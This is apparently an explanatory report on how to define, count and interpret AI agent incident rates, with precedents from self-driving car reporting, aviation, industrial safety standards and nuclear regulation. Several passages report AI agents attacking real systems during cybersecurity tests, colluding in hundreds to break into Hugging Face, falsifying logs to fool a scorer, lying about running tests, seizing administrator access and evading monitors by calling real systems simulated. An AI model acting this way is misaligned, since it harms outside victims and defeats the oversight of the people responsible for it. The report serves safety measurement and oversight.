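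The closest precedent is self-driving car testing. For about a decade, California required companies to report how often their test cars left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Like the autonomy scores above, this measured how often a machine needed a person.

The California Code of Regulations rule *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered disengagements that occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company filed an annual report giving the location of each disengagement, who or what had triggered it, and a plain-language description of the cause. Companies also had to report the miles their cars had driven, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

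*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that each company had its own definition of when safety "required" the driver to take over. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out the cases where nothing bad would have happened. Yet many of the takeovers that companies did report were precautionary, because drivers had instructions to take control if they had any doubt.

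Two equally good cars can each drive 10,000 miles with 20 takeovers and still have different reported rates. One company counts all 20 takeovers and reports one every 500 miles. The other runs simulations, decides that only two takeovers were necessary, and reports one every 5,000 miles, which makes its car look ten times better.

The published rates varied by far more than that. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in 2016, or about one every 5,100 miles. Waymo drove over 95% of all the miles that year, so the other eight companies together averaged at least one disengagement every 14 miles. Waymo's cars may well have been much better, but the reports don't show how much of the gap came from better driving rather than easier roads or a narrower definition of disengagement.

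Industry-wide averages were no more useful. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of about 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, of which two companies filed about 147,000. Those two companies described every human takeover as "operator takeover". In 2022, Apple alone filed 73% of the reports. Companies also relied heavily on stock phrases, so the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 contain only 542 distinct descriptions.

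Companies still used the figures when they were flattering. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved, to one every 11,017 miles. It later said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which collected the reports, warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" and noted that they left out simulations, private roads and services running under a commercial deployment permit.

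Companies counted differently, and at least one discarded takeovers it judged unnecessary, but there is no evidence here that any company chose its definition to look better. Waymo's approach fits the wording of the rule, which covered only takeovers that safety required. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the later reform, however, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones. Given this discrepancy, it is hard to accuse a company of manipulation for following the text of the rule.

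The DMV first tried to fix the definition of a disengagement. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports of every disengagement, in standard categories and regardless of what simulations predicted. The only exceptions were disengagements expected in a planned test or at the edge of the permitted area. Commenters objected that reporting routine events with no bearing on safety would be burdensome. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the DMV agreed and dropped disengagement reporting altogether.

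The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what companies must now report:

| Event or quantity | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
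| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | Crashes, reported in the federal format | Testing and deployment |

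Counting hard braking is the biggest improvement, because the car's instruments can record it and nobody has to judge whether it was necessary. A company could still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold, which might be less safe. System failures leave more room for interpretation, because the DMV excludes precautionary takeovers and a company still has to decide which takeovers were precautionary. The old problem could therefore return on a smaller scale.

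### Remedies and their costs

A fixed definition would prevent the denominator tricks in the first example, but California's experience shows that one is hard to write. A broad definition fills the reports with harmless events, and a narrow one leaves companies to decide what matters. A broad definition should create less work with AI agents, because the harness records each action automatically and nobody has to write it up. The greater problem is that agents change quickly, so a definition written in January may fit badly by June. A company that changes its definition should recalculate earlier months and publish both versions for a while. That requires keeping the raw logs, which are expensive to store and may contain private data.

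Pairing measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one figure often leaves the other unchanged or makes it worse. For instance, an autonomy score could appear next to the difficulty of the tasks and the number of later repairs. The defect retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose would pair well with the unreviewed share. If staff approve without reading, "reviewed" work should have about as many defects as similar unreviewed work. The work compared has to be similar because people tend to review the riskiest changes, which may have more defects even after good review. This comparison requires a system that labels each piece of work with the review it got and links it to later defects.

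Chan and colleagues propose a list of agents' permissions. If dated, it would show when a team has moved work into a category that needs no review. Someone has to decide which actions belong on the list, collect the permissions from every team and update them regularly, or the list will soon be wrong.

Random audits test whether the labels in the log are true. An auditor might draw 300 actions and check whether a person examined the ones marked as reviewed. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At five minutes per action, the audit would take 25 hours. The auditor must choose the sample, and the team shouldn't know in advance which actions it will contain. An audit can't find actions that were never logged. It also can't easily establish whether someone read a prompt before approving it, and planted test cases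 work better for that.

Letting outsiders see the logs guards against lenient self-audits. California's new rules for self-driving cars are a useful model, because they let the DMV demand specific information about an incident and suspend or restrict a company's permit if it doesn't answer. An AI agent's logs are harder to share than a car's because they may contain customers' data, passwords and unreleased code. Showing the logs only to selected auditors protects this information, but everyone else then has to trust those auditors, who need enough time and expertise to notice what a company has left out.

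The last remedy is to keep the figure out of decisions about pay and promotion, which removes much of the motive to manipulate it. This argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on experiments with AI agents. The remedy would not prevent honest drift or stop tired staff from approving prompts unread. People also tend to ignore a figure that has no consequences, and managers who see it may still let it influence their opinion of a team. A company could instead attach consequences to the harm its agents cause, which is closer to what it cares about, but teams would then have a reason not to report incidents.

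## What an incident rate measures

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is the amount of agent activity in which they could have happened. To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know which events the company counted, how severe they had to be, how the company measured exposure, and how it looked for incidents. For one set of incidents at Anthropic, these choices change the rate more than a thousandfold.

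### How severe an event has to be

Suppose one agent misreads an instruction and deletes rows from a live database. Another tells its user that it ran tests when it didn't, but the code works. A company would want to know about both events, but the severity scales now in use treat them very differently.

Anthropic scored flagged Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. In the example, deleting the rows would score 7 and lying about the tests close to 0. Leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. Anthropic separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so a deletion the user ordered doesn't count against the agent.

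METR grades incidents in almost the opposite way. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and grades each for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness as the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Both have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tiers are for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. By these criteria, the list would include the lie about the tests, which did no damage, but not the honest mistake, regardless of how much data it destroyed.

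The legal definitions start much higher. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds:

- death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
- death or injury that results from loss of control of a model
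- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

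The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. Companies get longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines don't rank the harms by severity.

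| Scale | Honest mistake that deletes live data | Lie that does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harm scale | Counts, at about 7 out of 10 | Scores close to 0 |
| METR's overreach and deception tiers | Doesn't count | Counts |
| California's SB 53 | Counts only if it injures someone or causes a catastrophe | Counts only if it subverts the developer's controls and shows a greater catastrophic risk |
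| EU Code of Practice | Counts only if the harm is serious | Doesn't count |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably qualifies as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. California's definition is harder to apply. The attack caused no known deaths or billion-dollar losses, so only the category for deception could cover it, and a lawyer could argue for or against that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined agents' logs and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. They were also taking a test at the time, although it was designed to measure hacking ability and not deception.

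A company that tracked only legally reportable incidents would have almost nothing to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a sensible alternative, which is to define safety incidents broadly within the company and then check each one against the reporting laws.

These lists also lack a measure of exposure. California will publish a yearly summary of reported incidents from January 2027, but developers don't have to report how much work their agents did, so nobody will be able to calculate a rate from it. Comparing companies by METR's list would be worse, because 21 of its 44 cases come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. This makes Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI, when it may just have disclosed more.

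Even with a good threshold, a single rate can mislead because it counts every incident above the threshold equally. Suppose a company has ten incidents in spring that cost $1,000 each, and five in summer, one of which costs $1 million. The rate halves while the total cost rises about a hundredfold. It is better to publish a separate rate for each level of severity and describe the worst incidents individually.

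### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer blocked both actions, so neither would appear in a count of harmful events.

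One reason to count near misses is that they are more common than incidents. If a team has two incidents one quarter and one the next, the drop is almost no evidence of improvement. If its near misses fall from 40 to 20 over the same period, with the same exposure, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Near misses can also reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. OpenAI describes several warnings in the two months before the Hugging Face break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. Staff took the store offline, made repairs and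 resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had noticed several at the time, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Recording near misses would have helped only if someone had put the reports together. If the severity threshold had been low enough, the outage would have counted as an incident by itself, and OpenAI would have had to investigate it.

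A count of near misses can rise because monitoring has improved or because staff are more willing to report them, so a rise isn't necessarily a bad sign. A count of blocked actions is a poor substitute because automated reviewers also block many harmless actions.

### What Anthropic counted in 141,006 runs

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

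Anthropic's figure of 141,006 counts runs in which Claude could have obtained unintended internet access. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open connection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) makes the stronger claim that the AI had open, unintended internet access that many times.

The number of incidents also depends on how one counts. In four runs of the same test, Claude attacked the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Anthropic counts those four runs as one incident, so the three incidents involve six runs. Another incident was a single run in which Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in about an hour.

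Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
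|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents ÷ 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | Runs that might have had internet access |
| 6 runs ÷ 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 | The same runs, with each attack counted separately |
| 4 incidents ÷ 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | A very broad mix of tests and training |

Dividing four incidents by 141,006 would be a mistake because the fourth came from outside that set. The last figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of risk because the wider search included a lot of activity unrelated to attacking computers.

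A more useful exposure would be the number of runs in which Claude had both an open connection and an instruction to attack something. If 2,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, Claude attacked a real organisation in six of them, or 0.3%. That is about 70 times the rate per run in the table.

None of these figures covers every intrusion by Claude during testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in August in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The figures also do not apply to customers, because Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

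### How much a few incidents can tell you

Three incidents give only a rough idea of the underlying rate, because chance could easily have produced one or seven instead. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of underlying averages reasonably compatible with the count. For rare, independent events, the standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more incidents if the true average were 0.6, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if it were 8.8.

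Dividing both ends by 141,006 gives a rate between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000. The interval narrows as incidents accumulate:

| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the average | Top of the range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

A trend is hard to spot when there are few incidents. Suppose a company has three incidents one quarter and six the next, with the same exposure. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, six or more of the nine would still fall in the second quarter about 25% of the time.

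A count of zero needs a different calculation. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in the tens of millions of internal coding runs it examined, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour, such as an agent consistently scheming against its operators.

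If each run has a probability *p* of triggering a top-level alert, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So if *n* runs trigger no alerts, *p* is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

OpenAI hasn't given an exact number of runs. If it was 20 million, the upper limit is 3 in 20 million, or about one top-level alert per 6.7 million runs. This is a strong result, but it applies only to the everyday coding that OpenAI monitored, not to agents under test, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

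If 600 of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, the other 400 amount to one alert per 50,000 runs. This is not an incident rate, because the alerts may include harmless conversations and miss harmful ones that didn't look suspicious.

### Incidents that nobody finds

To get from alerts to incidents, a company has to remove the false alarms and allow for what the monitor missed:

estimated incidents = alerts × share that are real incidents ÷ catch rate

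Suppose staff review the 400 alerts and find that 40 of them, or 10%, were real incidents. The true number of incidents is about 80 if the monitor catches half of them, and about 400 if it catches a tenth.

The same correction applies when the count is zero. If OpenAI's monitor would catch only half of the cases that belong at the highest level, the upper limit doubles to one in 3.3 million runs. If it would catch only 10%, the limit rises to one in 670,000.

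The catch rate is hard to measure. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. If they reported 30, then by the rule of three the monitor probably misses less than 10% of such cases. But employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may also miss problems that are too subtle for them to notice.

Anthropic tested its safeguards on its own incidents and found that the automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three in the original disclosure. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

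Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, the one with the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as not real. If monitors are worst at detecting the most serious events, dividing by an average catch rate will underestimate how often those events occur.

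Victims may not notice either. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. If Anthropic had published an incident rate at the end of June, it would have been zero, even though at least two of the four incidents had already happened. Recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were, and a company should revise its earlier figures as it discovers more incidents.

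### One incident or 700

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes them as an organisation with its own hierarchy and management rules.

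If the 700 agents had acted independently, we could estimate the attack rate very precisely. Assuming OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 2.3% of them attacked, and the 95% interval would be about 2.2% to 2.5%.

But the agents strongly influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in. An agent's decision to attack depended heavily on whether it had found the board and seen others attacking. The next launch of 30,000 agents might therefore produce no attackers or several thousand, and the narrow interval around 2.3% doesn't help predict which.

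Events that tend to occur together are said to be clustered, and there is a standard formula for how much information clustering removes. If *n* agents work in groups of *m*, the effective number of independent agents is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*ρ* (rho) measures how alike the agents in a group behave, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for identical behaviour. When 30,000 agents are divided into 100 groups of 300, they provide the same amount of information as about 970 independent agents if *ρ* is 0.1, and about 111 if it is 0.9.

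An estimate of how often such incidents happen should therefore count the break-in once, as OpenAI does. A separate column should record its size, including the number of agents (700), the systems they reached and the cost of the damage. A company that recorded only "one incident" would give the break-in the same weight as one agent deleting one table.

An incident rate also needs a rule for when several events count as one incident. A reasonable rule is to group events that have the same immediate cause and the same victim, which would make Anthropic's four attacks on one company a single incident. A broader rule would group all events that one fix would have prevented. All four of Anthropic's incidents might then count as one, because they all happened in misconfigured environments from the same outside partner. The narrower rule is better for counting victims, and the broader one is better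 for counting failures of the company's controls. Either is acceptable if the company chooses it in advance, so that it can't lower its rate after a bad month by merging incidents.

Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. The runs that OpenAI monitored came from a limited number of models, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose a failure depends on the combination of model version and task type, so that it appears in nearly all runs of an affected combination and in no others. If the 20 million runs covered 200 combinations, the company has only 200 independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of affected combinations is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. A new model or a new kind of task could create an affected combination.

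### Choosing the exposure

Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a newer one that works longer and finishes more of what it starts. Each agent handles 10,000 sessions in a month:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent-hours | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Completed tasks | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Incidents per 100,000 actions | 5.0 | 1.5 |
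| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per 1,000 completed tasks | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The new agent's incident rate is less than a third of the old agent's per action, 50% higher per session, and the same per completed task. All three comparisons are accurate, so the seller of the new agent could choose to report only the per-action rate.

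Actions are the natural unit of exposure for judging a review process, because a reviewer makes one decision per action. But an agent that takes many small, harmless steps will have a low rate per action without being any safer. Agent-hours have the opposite problem, because a model that does the same work in half the time and causes the same harm will have twice the rate per hour.

Sessions vary too much in length to be comparable. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but a session in which someone asks for a typo fix counts just as much. Sessions can also come from a selected group, such as the flagged sessions in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode.

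Completed tasks are usually the best denominator for deciding whether to use an agent, because the company wants the work done and can compare the agent with a person doing the same work. The tasks have to be similar, though. If a new agent gets harder tasks than the old one did, an equal rate per task may hide an improvement.

The public and the company's customers bear the total harm, whatever the exposure. In the table, incidents rise from 10 to 15 although the rate per completed task is unchanged. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. If that is extra work, incidents per change would have to fall by 20% to keep the total the same (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). If an agent's incident rate halved while its work grew tenfold, it would cause five times as many incidents. A company should therefore publish the count and the exposure alongside the rate.

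### Why test results are not incident rates

Companies also publish how often their agents misbehave in tests, and these percentages can be far higher than any incident rate. Anthropic recreated the malicious-package incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

It would be wrong to conclude that 30% of the newer models' sessions with customers end in serious harm. Testers put the agent in a tempting situation every time, often with the safeguards off, whereas in ordinary use the situation may hardly ever arise. For one kind of situation, the rate in the field is a product of several factors:

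field rate = how often the situation arises × how often the agent then misbehaves × how often the safeguards fail × how often harm follows

A test usually measures only how often a model acts harmfully once a situation arises. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models did so 30% of the time. Suppose a similar situation arises in one session in 100,000, the safeguards miss 11% of harmful actions, and half of those missed cause harm. That gives about one incident in 6 million sessions. If the situation arises in one session in 1,000, the same 30% gives about one incident in 60,000 sessions.

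The second factor may differ between tests and real use. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if they had thought the systems were real. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so such statements offer limited reassurance. A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

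Tests are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. The drop from 80% to 30% is decent evidence that the newer models are less reckless in this kind of situation. But they won't necessarily cause 60% fewer incidents, because customers may trust a better model with more dangerous work.

Tests can also show how much a real outcome depended on luck. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the record, and in most of these reruns the model carried on attacking. A log of real events would include only the original run, making the model's behaviour look better than it usually is.

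Finally, a test covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits and that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Its pre-release tests therefore did not show how the models would behave in one. The company has since added such an exercise.

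## How aviation, nuclear power and other industries set numerical safety targets

Deciding whether an incident rate is low enough requires choosing a limit. Regulators in several hazardous industries have published their limits and the reasoning behind them. Some of the best-known figures rest on rough assumptions that are decades old. Most of the limits apply to a calculation that engineers make about a design, often before it enters service, rather than to the number of accidents that occur.

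### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

In the 1960s, British regulators had to decide how reliable Concorde's systems needed to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, retraces their calculation:

| Step | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million flight hours |
| The tenth of those caused by the aircraft's systems | 1 per 10 million |
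| That tenth shared equally among 100 catastrophic failure conditions | 1 per billion |

A failure condition is a state the aircraft can end up in, such as losing all control of the tail, whatever faults caused it. The regulators divided by 100 for convenience, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a design met the limit until engineers had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European counterpart to the FAA's guidance, states that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause three times as many severe accidents as the regulators intended to allow.

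Less serious failures may happen more often. From one class to the next, the limit changes by a factor of 100:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
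| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers calculate the last figure from the failure rates of parts, because no manufacturer could confirm it by flying. By the rule of three, confirming it would require three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 1,000 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once in 10 million hours, so the chance that it fails during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 in 10 million. Its backup fails four times in a million hours without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken can reach 0.4%. Multiplying the two chances gives one double failure per billion flights, or one per 2.5 billion flight hours. That rate is within the limit, but the FAA would still reject the design because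 it wants the chance of a hidden failure like this to stay below 0.1%. Testing the backup every 250 hours would fix the problem.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens.

The FAA says that these values are not goals for the accident rate. They leave out pilot errors, for example, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. The analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response isn't too demanding.

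That assumption failed in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, false readings from one sensor caused the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated this malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The choice of class mattered more than any of the probabilities, because a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

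### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation sets the one-in-a-billion probability for the failure condition and gives the software a level of development rigour instead of a probability. People often misread the figure as meaning that aircraft software fails once in a billion hours.

Pumps wear out, and the failure rate across a large number of them is fairly predictable. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. A second computer running the same program doesn't protect against the error, since both will make the same mistake at the same moment.

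The FAA adds that nobody can test a complex system in every state it might enter. It therefore asks for more careful development where a malfunction would do more harm. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, turns this into five levels:

| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, showing that each can change the outcome by itself |
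| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

A typical objective is to trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so an engineer can't assign a Level A program a failure rate of one in a billion and multiply it by the rates for pumps and valves. The weakness is that nobody can say how much safer Level A software is than Level B. The main evidence for the levels is the good safety record of aircraft whose software was developed to them.

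### Protection on demand and protection all the time

Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. It sets failure rates in four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). In an example from an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a machine without a safety function would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, to once in 800 years, is rated SIL 1.

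Each level has two definitions because some safety functions operate only in an emergency and others operate all the time. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, divides the two at one demand a year, meaning one occasion when the function is needed.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when called on | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
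| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Confusing the two columns can be dangerous. Another of the IEC's examples is a valve that has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. It reduces the risk by a factor of 150, so it fails about once in 150 demands. If the pressure gets that high once in ten years, the vessel bursts once in 1,500 years. If the pressure got that high every hour, the vessel would burst about every six days with the same valve.

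A safety function in constant use has no separate demands to count. Its rate of dangerous failures is therefore the rate of hazardous events, so that rate has to be low enough by itself, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains.

IEC 61508 also separates random failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic ones, such as a software error or a mistaken specification. The IEC says it introduced the levels because of systematic failures, since engineers in the 1970s had concentrated on hardware that wore out. In a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, the main cause was a faulty specification in 44%, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%. The main cause was present before the system entered service in about two-thirds of the incidents. The sample is small, but it suggests that a calculation based only on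 the wear of parts would miss the causes of most such incidents.

### One damaged reactor core in 10,000 years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted, and adopted them in 1986. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of prompt death in an accident for people within a mile of the plant, and no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles.

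Later industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications, turns these into annual limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. These limits imply ordinary annual risks of about 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.

These limits are hard to apply to a particular plant because the number of deaths depends on where people live and how quickly they can leave. The NRC therefore also uses a benchmark for damage to the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

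The NRC's safety advisers proposed the figure in 1980, partly because they doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower one, given the possibility of earthquakes and sabotage. An industry group supported the same figure in 1981, arguing that an accident like Three Mile Island would then happen only once in several decades across all the reactors the group expected. The commission included the figure in its drafts of 1982 and 1983, dropped it from the final policy in 1986, and endorsed it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

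A short calculation connects the benchmark to the limit on prompt deaths. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment building then fails one time in ten, a large release occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years. The plant meets the limit of 1 in 2 million if an average person living within a mile has no more than a 5% chance of dying promptly in such a release.

### Estimating an event that almost never happens

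Nobody can measure a rate of one in 10,000 years at a single plant, so analysts estimate it from the rates of more common events. An event tree starts with something that goes wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one safeguard to every combination of broken parts and errors that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probabilities of the event tree's branches.

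Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that power won't return before the batteries run out and the core overheats.

If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Core damage from this sequence would then happen once in 500,000 years (0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002).

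But the generators may share a weakness, such as bad fuel. If 5% of failures affect both machines, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.14%, and core damage happens once in about 150,000 years. That is more than three times the risk if the failures were independent. Analysts repeat this calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results.

The method is good for identifying which safeguards matter most, but its total is less reliable because it leaves out any sequence of events that nobody thought of. In 1987, the NRC's advisers wrote of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk and stressed that the methods mainly covered a plant's design, not how well people ran it. Partly for such reasons, the NRC doesn't use the core damage figure as a licensing requirement.

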